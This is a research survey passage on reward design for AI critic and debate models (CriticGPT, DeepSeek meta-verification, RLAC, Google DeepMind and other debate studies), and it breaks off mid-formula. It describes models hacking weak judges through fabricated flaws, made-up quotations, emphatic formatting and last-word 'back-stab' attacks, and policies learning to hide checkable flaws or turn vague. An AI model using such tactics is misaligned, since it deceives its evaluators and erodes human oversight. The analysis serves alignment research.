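Developers of real critic models have tried to make the reward depend on more than whether evaluators believe a claim. In 2024, OpenAI built CriticGPT from a GPT-4 family model, using RLHF on contractors' rankings of several critiques of the same code. But if the contractors could not check a claim, the reward depended on whether it sounded right.

McAleese and colleagues chose not to train only on ordinary code, partly because contractors might have trouble judging critiques that made "obscure claims". In most of the training examples, therefore, a contractor had inserted a bug and described it. In most cases, the contractor also confirmed that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then rated new critiques of the altered code, already knowing of one real flaw in it.

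Contractors who had no description of a known bug to refer to often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. Having one made them agree noticeably more. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse at catching bugs, and McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because inconsistent ratings had produced a poorer reward model.

Knowing about one bug lets a contractor check only whether a critique mentions that bug. Most critiques contain several claims, and the contractor still has to judge the rest by reading and testing. The rating form asked whether a critique included a fake problem, on a scale with "I'm unsure" in the middle, but contractors agreed less on their other ratings than on whether the critique had caught the known bug. A critique that names the known bug and adds a plausible but invented one can therefore still rank above a critique that names only the known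 bug. Judging the other claims can be hard. In one published example, CriticGPT made two specific objections to a short encryption program, one about the choice of software library and one about an unused security tag. According to the caption, at least one of CriticGPT's comments is a hallucinated bug, but the caption does not identify which one.

CriticGPT was also more likely to catch a bug when it made more claims, and models that invented more bugs caught more real ones. The researchers controlled this with a search that sampled 28 critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

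reward model's score + bonus × number of claims.

An extra claim raises the total score if it lowers the reward model's score by less than the bonus, so a larger bonus works like a smaller penalty c, and the critic reports more real bugs and more false ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best training data, because finding out would have required running the whole training process for each setting. CriticGPT's critiques contained fewer invented problems than ChatGPT's but far more than human reviewers' critiques. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques often deleted some of its comments, and the edited critiques fell between CriticGPT's and the human reviewers' in how many invented problems they contained.

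One result is hard to interpret because there were no known flaws to check the critic's claims against. McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors who saw its critique agreed 24% of the time that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor re-rated flawless answers without a critique, the rating fell that low only 6% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the critic finds real errors outside programming, and it probably does. But the 24% measures how often contractors accepted the critic's claims, so it would also rise if they believed false ones. The comparison also favours the critic because it covers only answers the critic had objected to.

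The critic did not significantly help contractors on hard competition problems, where test suites determined the right verdict. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct and could not run either. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic failed to find the bugs, so the result provides little evidence about whether contractors would have recognised a true objection.

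### Rewarding the right score

DeepSeek's critic for mathematical proofs, which the company calls a verifier, learned from expert judgements. Mathematicians scored each training proof s = 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it was fatally flawed. The verifier listed the problems it found and gave its own score s′. As Shao and colleagues describe it, the first version of the reward was

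R = R_format × R_score, with R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

where R_format is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 otherwise.

This reward depends only on how accurately the verifier scores the proof as a whole, so marking down a sound proof lowers it, but inventing an error does not if the score is right. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because step 4 divides by zero. A verifier that reports this error but scores the proof 0.5 receives a reward of 0.5, while one that invents an error in step 9 and scores the proof 0 receives the full reward of 1. Shao and colleagues warned that the verifier could earn full reward on flawed proofs while "hallucinating non-existent issues". To do so, it would have to recognise a bad proof without locating the error, perhaps from the difficulty of the problem or a suspiciously short argument.

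Their remedy was to check the flaw claims too, which they call meta-verification. Experts read the verifier's analyses and scored how accurate and well justified they were, again as 0, 0.5 or 1. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these scores, and its verdict became a third factor in the reward:

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

An analysis that the meta-verifier identifies as invented now gets no reward, even if its score is right. On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 while the scores stayed as accurate as before, so a test of score accuracy alone would have missed the improvement.

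However, the meta-verifier itself measured the rise from 0.85 to 0.96. Training rewarded the verifier for satisfying the meta-verifier, so some of the gain may come from false claims that the meta-verifier fails to recognise as false. Using new proofs does not guard against this if the meta-verifier makes the same mistakes on them. The expert labels are the reason to think most of the gain is real. Mathematicians can check an alleged error in a competition proof, so the meta-verifier learned from claims that experts had checked. Such labels would not exist for claims that experts cannot check.

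Later in the project, the models also did the labelling. For each new proof, the verifier wrote several independent analyses, and the system ran several meta-verifications of each analysis that reported a problem. An analysis counted as valid if most of its meta-verifications confirmed it. The proof received the lowest score that any analysis gave it, if enough valid analyses agreed on that score. If the checks upheld no problem, the proof received a 1, and unclear cases went to experts or were discarded. This process completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks.

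Majority voting removes errors that vary from one check to the next but reinforces errors that most checks share. If each of five independent checks has a 20% chance of confirming an invented flaw, a majority will confirm it only 6% of the time. If the invented flaw is more plausible and each check has a 60% chance of confirming it, a majority will confirm it 68% of the time. A sound proof would then get a low label, and the next verifier would earn reward for objecting to the proof.

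Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *OmniVerifier-M1* that a meta-verifier, a model that grades a critic's explanations, is highly vulnerable to exploitation during reinforcement learning. They trained critics of generated images with a fixed rule instead. The critic draws a box around the faulty region and is rewarded according to how much the box overlaps with one in the training data. These critics did as well on a test of image checking as critics trained with a meta-verifier. For one of the two models they trained, accuracy was 67.1% with the fixed rule and 67.0% with the meta-verifier.

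The explanation-trained critics did as well as those trained under the rule, which suggests that the rule barely reduces accuracy but doesn't show that it prevented any exploitation. Both methods compared the critic's output with a flaw already in the training data. Checking the box also verifies only the location, so a critic could mark the correct hand in a picture and object to its colour when the fault is a sixth finger.

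### Paying only for confirmed failures

In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the critic names one way in which an answer fails, and an external program, the validator, tests the claim, so the reward does not depend on what anyone believes. If the validator confirms the failure, the critic receives 1 and the policy 0. Otherwise the rewards are swapped. With a reliable validator, q is close to 1 for a genuine claim and close to 0 for a fabricated one.

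For short biographies, the critic flags a statement as false and cites the sentence it comes from. The validator first confirms that the statement appears in that sentence, because the critic could otherwise win by flagging an error that the biography does not contain. The validator then checks the statement against Wikipedia. For code, the critic proposes an input. The validator runs both the policy's program and a reference solution on that input, and counts a difference in output as a failure.

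Wu and colleagues give an example of how training changed the critic. Reviewing a biography of Amina Wadud, the untrained critic denied that she was a prominent Islamic scholar based in the United States. The trained critic objected instead to the statement that she had led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque, noting that the prayer took place in a church hall.

The policy also improved. In one small model's eight-sentence biographies, the share of factual statements that were correct rose from 62% to 82%. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, making true and false claims equally likely to earn reward, the share was 61%. They describe this as a fall below the untrained model, but the difference is about the size of the variation between repeated runs, so it is safer to conclude that the benefit disappeared entirely.

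The critic still makes many false claims under this scheme. It is instructed to object to every answer, even sound ones, and its only penalty for a failed objection is the missed reward. In the programming experiments, only about four in ten of the trained critic's tests exposed a real error. These false claims do little harm because the policy loses reward only when the validator confirms a claim.

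The critic's reward therefore depends on the validator, which can miss requirements that people left unwritten. In one programming task, a function has to resize a drawing canvas, "filling the new area with empty pixels". The policy's program returned a blank canvas. The critic objected that resizing should preserve the existing drawing, as in a normal drawing application. Most programmers would agree, but the task never says so. The validator checks the objection by comparing outputs with the reference solution, which another model wrote. If the reference solution had also returned a blank canvas, the critic would have received no reward for the same objection.

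A genuine claim that no validator can confirm receives no reward, just like a fabricated one. This training gives the critic no incentive to report that a program's design will be hard to maintain, or that a biography is accurate in every sentence but misleading as a whole. The critic learns to look for flaws that a test or an encyclopaedia can confirm, and the policy receives full reward for answers that have only other kinds of flaws.

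## Experiments in which critics invented flaws

The calculations above assume a critic that has adapted to its reward. Critics also invent flaws when nothing rewards them for it. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues measured how often this happens, without training any model. One copy of a strong model, the policy, answered a task. Another copy, the critic, read the answer and chose whether to agree or object, giving reasons. After both had argued their case, a weaker model from the same family judged whether the answer was correct. On programming tasks, the critic's instructions warned that it would lose if it objected to an answer that the judge then found correct.

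The tasks were almost 1,000 programming contest problems and 120 grid puzzles. In a grid puzzle, the solver sees several pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers knew which answers were right from hidden tests for the programs and stored solutions for the puzzles, but the judge had neither and could not run code.

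The table shows how often each critic objected to a sound answer. The last column shows how much better the judge did than when it heard only the policy's defence of its own answer, in points of macro-F1. Macro-F1 is a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers.

| Policy and critic | Judge | Task | Objections to sound answers, as a share of all answers | As a share of all objections | Judge's improvement |
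|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.8% | 3% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 1.7% | 8% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 3.0% | 17% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 3.5% | 15% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 10.7% | 33% | −0.2 |

A rate of 10.7% means that a third of this critic's objections were to sound programs. The critic objected to 63% of flawed programs and 16% of sound ones, so an objection had a likelihood ratio of about 4. The larger Qwen critic objected to 73% of flawed programs and 5% of sound ones, for a ratio of about 15, close to that of the cautious critic in the earlier example.

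Critics fabricated flaws at least as often as these rates show, because an objection counted as right whenever the answer was wrong, even if the critic named a flaw the answer did not have.

### An invented trace of a correct program

One false objection concerned a program that passed all ten of its hidden tests. The program keeps a count that starts at 3, lowers it at the end of each step, and can calculate a result only when the count is below 2. When the critic traced an example by hand, it left out the line that lowers the count. It therefore concluded that the count stayed at 3, the calculation never ran, and the program printed −1 instead of the correct 3. In fact, the count falls to 1 and then to 0, the calculation runs, and the program prints 3. The policy pointed out the omitted line in its reply, but the critic repeated the same trace.

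The trace looks careful to a reader who doesn't run the program, because it has numbered steps, real variable names and a specific wrong output, but running the program would have exposed the mistake at once. In the two code pairings whose critics Elasky and colleagues reviewed, 65–85% of the objections to correct programs relied on false traces like this one.

The researchers think critics invent flaws more often in code because a false trace is easy to make plausible. A false rule for a puzzle is harder to defend, since the judge can test it against several worked examples. But these critics were never trained on the judge's verdicts, so what the judge finds plausible cannot have shaped them. A simpler reason may be that the critic, like the judge, could not run the code and so had no way to catch its own mistake.

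The difference between code and puzzles may also come from the critic models. The puzzle critics were Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, while the code critics were weaker open-weight models. Elasky and colleagues did not test any model on both kinds of task. The weakest code critic had by far the highest rate of false objections, so capability could account for much of the gap.

The worked examples did not prevent every invented flaw either. On one puzzle, Opus 4.6 found the right rule and predicted a row identical to the policy's. It then misread a 6 in the policy's row as a 7 and objected that 7 was not a permitted colour. It maintained this objection even after the policy quoted the row again.

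### Checking a critic and deferring to it

A judge can check an objection against the answer or accept the critic's verdict on trust. To see which they did, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' verdicts and label whether each judge had done work of its own, such as tracing the code or constructing a test.

When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. The rate for the smallest Qwen judge fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. These were also the two judges that the critic did not help. The other three did their own checking in at least 78% of cases with or without a critic. A single model produced the labels behind all these figures, and no person spot-checked them.

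A judge that stops checking can also dismiss a true objection. In one gpt-oss case, the program should have printed 1 for an input of 0 but printed 4. The critic named this input but misstated the output as 0. The judge wrote a table that wrongly showed the program treating 0 as a special case, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

A June 2026 update to *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) casts doubt on the high checking rates. It compares the judges' verdicts when the critic was right and when it was wrong. Claude Opus had labelled the Qwen3.5-35B judge as checking almost every time, but the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The researchers now think the judges were "likely just rubber stamping", even though they had been prompted to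 verify.

The drop could have another cause, since critics tend to be wrong on harder questions and a judge from the same family may make the same mistakes on its own. But the error counts from the original study support the new reading. The Qwen3.5-122B critic was right about 89.4% of answers. Its judge was right about 78.3% when it saw only the answer and 87.9% after a full debate, so it would have done slightly better by copying the critic every time. A cleaner test would be to show a judge the same answer twice, once with a true objection and once with an invented one.

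When a critic is usually right, evaluators can sensibly label a batch of answers by copying its judgments. But if they do this while the critic is being trained, they are equally likely to accept genuine and fabricated claims, so the critic may not stay accurate.

Telling a judge to check harder does not reliably help. The original instructions required the judge to trace the program itself and to reject an answer only if it had found a failing input. In one case, the judge rejected a correct program that the policy and the critic had both described accurately. It claimed that the program would overwrite the end of a list, but the line just above prevents that. Removing the demands for scepticism raised the Qwen3.5-35B judge's score without a critic by about eight points and reduced the benefit of debate from 14.0 points to 7.3. The same change lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores.

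Some of the critic's apparent benefit also comes from comparing debate with one-sided advocacy. On the mathematics problems added in June, the gpt-oss judge scored 75.0 when given only the answer, 68.2 when also given the policy's arguments for it, and 74.6 after a full debate, so the critic did little more than offset the harm those arguments caused.

### Training a critic to win

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a critic that does receive a reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as both policy and critic on contest mathematics. The judge, which was not trained, was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The policy solved slightly fewer at first but soon overtook the judge.

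The judge voted eight times on each answer. The policy's reward was the fraction r of votes that went to it, and the critic's reward was 1 − r. These rewards are constant-sum because they always add up to 1.

Under this scheme, a critic is not penalized for a rejected objection. Suppose the answer is sound and the judge would approve it in all eight votes. A critic that concedes receives 0, while one that invents a flaw and changes two votes receives 0.25. Having no penalty corresponds to c = 0 in the earlier payoff formula, so objecting has a higher expected payoff than conceding whenever the probability of acceptance is above zero.

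The critic's instructions did not outweigh this. One version called the critic an "Honest Broker", told it to confirm correct solutions, and described misleading the judge as a failure of its role. Another asked for the strongest possible evidence against the answer. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, and both versions led to the same behaviour.

Even so, the critic did not mainly invent flaws. It learned to point out steps that the policy really had skipped, which the judge found convincing. It also learned to nitpick the wording of problems, for instance by asking whether the numbers could be complex, which sometimes won a few votes but seldom a majority. In one useful critique of fewer than 100 words, the critic objected that a minimum the policy had calculated could not be reached, because the cubic equation behind it would have only one real solution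 and the problem needed three. The judge worked through the algebra and ruled against the answer.

The critic also made the policy's training more stable. Without a critic, the policy's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Accuracy peaked at 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the policy according to the true answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers.

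The difference of two percentage points is less certain than it looks. It comes from three training runs without a critic and four with one, and the published 99.9% probability that the critic raised the peak counts repeated attempts at the same problem as independent evidence. The absence of a later decline is more important, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they cannot stop training there.

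These results depended on limiting each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long arguments. Kenton and colleagues conclude that hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of such training unless developers restrict the players. A word limit stops the critic from persuading the judge through length, but it doesn't change the critic's incentives. At 150 words, the critic began to use bold type and emphatic language, and it occasionally dominated again. The limit also makes genuine claims harder to defend, especially those about subtle flaws that take longer to explain.

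In a further experiment, the researchers kept the policy fixed and used the true answers to reward the critic. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for classifying answers as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Teaching a critic to recognise flaws therefore does not ensure that it can convince a judge of them. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict.

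### Weakening the judge

Kenton and colleagues then repeated the training with a weakened judge. They turned off its step-by-step reasoning and limited its visible reply to fewer than fifty words, so the judge was unlikely to solve the problems itself. The critic started from the same model and had the same reward.

This critic mainly bluffed. It made up quotations from the policy's answer, falsely said that the policy had misread the problem, and put its claims in bold type and capitals. Its false claims were often specific, like CriticGPT's hallucinated bugs. The judge was easily swayed. The critic's genuine objections were almost all about copying mistakes.

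| | Standard judge | Weakened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's resources | Step-by-step reasoning | No step-by-step reasoning and fewer than fifty words |
| Critic's main tactics | Real gaps in reasoning, and nitpicks about wording | Made-up quotations and false charges of misreading |
| Effect of adding a rebuttal | No advantage in early tests | Judge stayed accurate for longer, and the policy improved more |

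A made-up quotation is one of the easiest claims to check, because the judge has the policy's answer in front of it. The critic therefore adapted to the checks the judge actually made, rather than to the checks it could have made. A claim that the judge never checks earns the critic the same reward as one that nobody could check.

Of these experiments, this comparison comes closest to varying only the evaluator's ability to check claims. Its weakness is that the descriptions of the critic's behaviour come from a partly automated reading of transcripts. The researchers do not report how many claims were false under each judge, so the two acceptance probabilities are unknown.

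With the weakened judge, letting the policy answer the critique made the policy almost as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and no rebuttal. One likely reason is that the policy can point out that it never wrote the sentence the critic quotes. But the policy's replies also used bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic, so the extra round added persuasion on both sides. In Elasky and colleagues' untrained debates, later speeches hardly mattered. For the three judges that the critic helped, verdicts with and without those speeches agreed 94–99% of the time.

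The researchers also instructed the players to be dishonest. A policy told to give wrong answers soon ignored the instruction, because right answers won more votes. With the weakened judge, a critic told to mislead kept inventing arithmetic errors despite training. The policy's accuracy still improved about as much as with an ordinary critic. This can happen when better answers survive false objections more often than worse ones.

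### Harsh critiques and a weak judge

In another experiment, the critic came to rely on invented flaws without any instruction to mislead. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained Qwen3-30B as policy and critic on harder problems from a standard mathematics test. The judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in one set of runs and Qwen3-30B itself in another.

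After about 50 training steps with the smaller judge and the longer form of debate, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to attack every answer harshly, calling it incomplete or below the standard of a proof. The critic spoke twice in these debates and had the last word. It first agreed with the policy, then attacked it in the final speech, which the researchers call a back-stab strategy. The same trend appeared with the stronger judge, but it was slower and less extreme.

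The complaint that an answer falls short of a complete proof is harder to refute than a false trace, because it gives the judge no specific step to test. It is also hard to classify, since a solution to a contest problem may really omit some justification and still be correct. In that case, the critic has exaggerated a nitpick.

Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the debate, which did not reward honesty and did not let the policy reply to the critic's final speech. They suggest penalising the critic when the policy can show that a critique is spurious, or having both sides make closing statements at the same time. They do not know whether these changes would work or whether subtler failures would replace this one.

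The policy's accuracy rose during these runs despite the critic's behaviour. The published curves come from a single random seed, and the team had put more effort into the prompts for debate than into those for the comparison without a critic. Kenton and colleagues argue that the problems were also too easy for the starting model, which could already solve most of them. That may explain why the two studies disagree about whether debate reduces or increases exploitation of the judge. The word limits are another possible reason, since Kenton and colleagues saw their own critic take over when there were no limits.

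### Selecting the most damaging critique

Training is expensive, so *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, by Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment (2026), imitates it by selecting from many samples. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers and 50 critiques of each answer. A weaker judge read each critique and gave the probability that the answer was correct. The paper imitates a critic trained to persuade by choosing, out of ten critiques, the one that lowers this probability most. It imitates a trained policy by choosing the answer with the highest probability after such critiques.

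The instructions forbade the critic to concede, so when an answer was sound, it could only nitpick or invent flaws. Even so, adding a critic led to more accurate answers than having the judge choose alone. Using the most damaging critique instead of a typical one made almost no difference. According to a follow-up posted under the article, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a good deal, while selecting the harshest added little in most settings. This suggests that a judge may gain more from several independent critiques than from one chosen for its harshness. With so few questions, though, Gould and colleagues could not rule out a small benefit or a small harm from selecting the most damaging critique.

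One example shows how selection can favour a false statement within a correct objection. A token starts at the centre of a star with N arms of M points each and repeatedly moves to a random neighbouring point. The task is to find the average number of moves the token needs to visit every point. The policy guessed the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1), which fits the single example in the problem but is wrong in general.

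Both critiques tested the formula on two arms of one point each, where it gives 6. The weaker critique put the correct value at 6 as well, concluded that the formula happened to work here, and left the judge 59% confident in the answer. The stronger critique put the correct value at 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. Gould and colleagues present this as a successful counterexample.

The correct value is 5. The first move always reaches one of the two end points. To reach the other, the token must return to the centre and move outwards again. Each such pair of moves succeeds half the time, so this takes four more moves on average. The stronger critique was right that the formula fails, but its own figure was also wrong. The judge had to answer with a single word and had no room to do this calculation.

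Gould and colleagues also turned off the critic's private reasoning to save money. The critic often proposed several flaws and withdrew them one by one before finding a real one. By then the false claims had made the judge suspicious, and the real flaw was harder to believe.

### Answers that the experimenters could check

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer and imitated an evaluator's limits by withholding it from the judge. Running the code once would have exposed the invented trace, and a text search would have exposed the made-up quotations. The judges failed because they lacked the tools, time or ability to check claims that other people could have checked.

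When nobody can check the claims, the difference between how likely evaluators are to accept genuine and fabricated ones should be even smaller, so in this respect the experiments probably understate how much critics are rewarded for inventing flaws. Kenton and colleagues likewise expect plausible falsehoods to be harder to detect in subjective tasks than in mathematics. However, unlike a frozen judge, a human evaluator might grow sceptical.

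The answer key helped researchers adjust their experiments as well as measure the results. Wells and colleagues, for example, revised their prompts until the policy's reward closely matched its accuracy. A developer without a key might see the critic winning more often, but could not tell whether the answers had become worse or the critic more persuasive. The developer also could not tell whether a word limit had removed more bluffs than genuine objections.

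These answer keys also don't show whether a flaw claim is true. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right. If the policy reached the right answer through an invalid step, a critic that pointed out the step was making a genuine claim but was still supposed to lose. Elasky and colleagues reported in the first version of their post that models reached correct answers through nonsensical steps even on newly released olympiad problems.

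The answer key may also be wrong. Elasky and colleagues used debates to help review 1,140 tasks from BigCodeBench, a widely used programming benchmark, and their automated review flagged problems in 646 of them. One task asks for a series of dates that includes both the first and the last day. There are ten dates from 1 to 10 January, but the official test accepts only nine. Under this test, a critic's objection to a program that returns ten dates counts as correct, even though the program follows the instructions.

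## What the policy learns when objections cannot be checked

The verdicts that reward the critic also train the policy. Let a be the share of sound answers that the evaluator approves, b the share of flawed ones it approves, and p the probability that the policy's answer is flawed. If an approved answer earns 1 and a rejected one 0, the policy's average reward is

(1 − p)a + pb = a − p(a − b).

Producing fewer flawed answers raises this reward only in proportion to the reward gap, a − b. The gap is 0.4 both for an evaluator that approves 90% of sound answers and 50% of flawed ones and for a harsher one that approves 45% and 5%.

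Harsh objections have little effect on what the policy learns if they lower every answer's reward equally, because training compares answers with each other. In a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to the same problem. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and makes the answers with positive results more likely. Subtracting the average cancels out any reduction that all the answers share.

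Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how quickly a policy learns in this way when the evaluator errs at random. Writing J for the gap a − b, they find in the simplest case that

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η sets the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Flawed answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, nothing pushes the policy either way.

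### Sound answers, checkable flaws and uncheckable flaws

A policy might give some sound answers, some with a flaw the evaluator can check, and some with a flaw the evaluator cannot check. The critic loses nothing by objecting, so it objects to every answer. When it names a checkable flaw, the evaluator confirms it and the answer earns 0. It makes uncheckable claims about the other answers, which are genuine if the answer is flawed and fabricated if it is sound. A credulous evaluator believes 60% of these claims, and a dismissive one ignores them all.

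| Answer | Average reward from the credulous evaluator | Average reward from the dismissive evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.4 | 1 |
| Checkable flaw | 0 | 0 |
| Uncheckable flaw | 0.4 | 1 |

Neither evaluator rewards the policy for avoiding uncheckable flaws. The credulous evaluator also cuts the reward for avoiding checkable ones from 1 to 0.4. Dividing by the standard deviation partly offsets this cut. If half the answers are sound and the other half have checkable flaws, J/σ is 1/0.5 = 2 with the dismissive evaluator and 0.4/0.4 = 1 with the credulous one, so the policy learns half as fast with the credulous evaluator.

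With either evaluator, hiding a checkable flaw raises the reward as much as repairing it. Suppose a report contains a sum that the evaluator can redo and find wrong. The policy could correct the sum, or replace it with a wrong figure from a source the evaluator cannot open. Either change raises the reward by 1 with the dismissive evaluator and by 0.4 with the credulous one. The dismissive evaluator therefore gives the policy a stronger incentive both to repair checkable flaws and to hide them.

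The overall gap between approval rates for sound and flawed answers can start large and fall to zero during training. Suppose 40% of answers are sound, 30% have checkable flaws, and 30% have uncheckable ones. The dismissive evaluator approves every sound answer and half of the flawed ones, so the gap is 0.5. Once training has removed the checkable flaws, this evaluator approves everything and the gap is zero. If the remaining answers have kept their proportions, 57% of them are sound, and further training will not raise that share.

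In the model of Rad and colleagues, when several answers earn equal rewards, the one that was most common at the start gradually displaces the others. They derive this for different correct solutions to a problem, but the calculation depends only on the rewards, so it also applies to a sound answer and one with an uncheckable flaw. On problems where the policy already favours the flawed answer, training would make the sound one even rarer.

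All of this assumes that the critic attacks sound answers as often as uncheckably flawed ones. If it objects to a share h of the flawed answers and a share f of the sound ones, and the evaluator believes each objection with probability q, the gap between them is

q(h − f).

When q is 0.6, the cautious critic from the earlier example, which objects to 80% of flawed answers and 5% of sound ones, produces a gap of 0.45. The suspicious critic, which objects to 80% of flawed answers and 60% of sound ones, produces a gap of 0.12. The dismissive evaluator gets a gap of zero from either critic because it ignores the objections of both. Ignoring uncheckable objections loses nothing only when the critic is no more likely to object to a flawed answer than to a sound one.

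### Why accuracy rose under a misleading critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the policy reached about the same peak accuracy with a critic told to mislead as with an ordinary one, although the judge's verdicts became less accurate. The reward gap helps explain why. In an invented example, a judge that approved 40% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones would reject most right answers but still leave a gap of 0.3 in their favor. The paper reports the judge's overall performance, not its approval rates for right and wrong answers.

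Two features of the experiment make the result harder to interpret. The critic had instructions to defend wrong answers as well as attack right ones, which could have reversed the gap, but it earned reward only when judges ruled against the policy. The policy also had instructions to give wrong answers, so part of its improvement came from learning to ignore those instructions.

The result does not show that the policy learned to avoid uncheckable flaws, because the accuracy figures cover only final answers and would not reflect invalid steps. If the judge approves two wrong answers equally often, training does not favor either one, even if one contains a much worse error.

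A rise in accuracy is also weaker evidence of a useful reward than it seems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of unreliable rewards. In one, the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 percentage points on a standard mathematics test after training on random rewards, and 29.1 after training on true ones. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen many of the test problems.

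### Random errors and errors tied to the answer

Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training a small model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversing some of the verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of new problems.

| Reward gap J | Right programs approved | Wrong programs approved | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
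| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors slow learning without changing the final policy, provided the gap is positive. The experiment supports the claim about speed better than the claim about the final policy, because training stopped while the models with noisy rewards were still behind. Their analysis also shows that random errors do change the final policy when developers penalize it for moving away from the starting model, as they usually do in RLHF. Learning then stops where the reward and the penalty balance, and a smaller gap leaves the policy closer to the starting model.

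Some models tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, close to the 75.9% it reached with true rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although the gap was still 0.4. The survey also found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, so tolerance like Qwen's may be less typical than the literature suggests.

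A checker's errors are more dangerous when they depend on something the policy can put into its answers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract long decimals. Their checker approved every right answer and any wrong answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but stopped improving once nearly every answer earned full reward. When the word was "python", the model learned to write what looked like Python code and make up the output. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a checker that made no mistakes.

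Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how common a pattern is at the start and whether answers that contain it tend to be right. Rewarding a common pattern makes accuracy collapse if the pattern goes with wrong answers, but if it goes with right answers, accuracy rises and then stalls. A rare pattern that goes with wrong answers usually fades before it does any harm.

The evaluator's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to the outcome. In another test, the checker approved wrong answers slightly above or below the correct number, and accuracy stalled. When the researchers had it approve such answers on only one side, it made fewer errors at the start, but the results were worse. They suggest that the one-sided checker taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

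Gupta and Joshi describe a similar problem with real judges. In one study, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If half the answers were right, 81% accuracy would mean a gap of 0.62, which should be more than enough to improve the policy if the errors were random.

A critic's false objections are unlikely to be random, because the critic reads each answer before deciding what to say, and some answers are easier to attack than others.

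### Features that could pay

An answer without a checkable flaw earns 1 − oq on average, where o is the chance that the critic objects and q is the chance that the evaluator believes the objection. Any feature that lowers o or q raises the reward, even if it makes the answer no better. When the critic objects to everything, o is 1 and only features that make objections less believable can raise the reward.

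Vagueness is the best supported of these. If each statement in an answer has a 98% chance of being right and one proven error removes the whole reward, the expected reward is 0.98 for an answer with one statement and 0.36 for an answer with fifty. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that a model rewarded only for the share of its statements that were correct learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers.

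Rewarding detail as well leaves another loophole, because a policy can fill its answer with correct statements about something else. In one early experiment, someone asked who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues therefore settled on the reward

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB,

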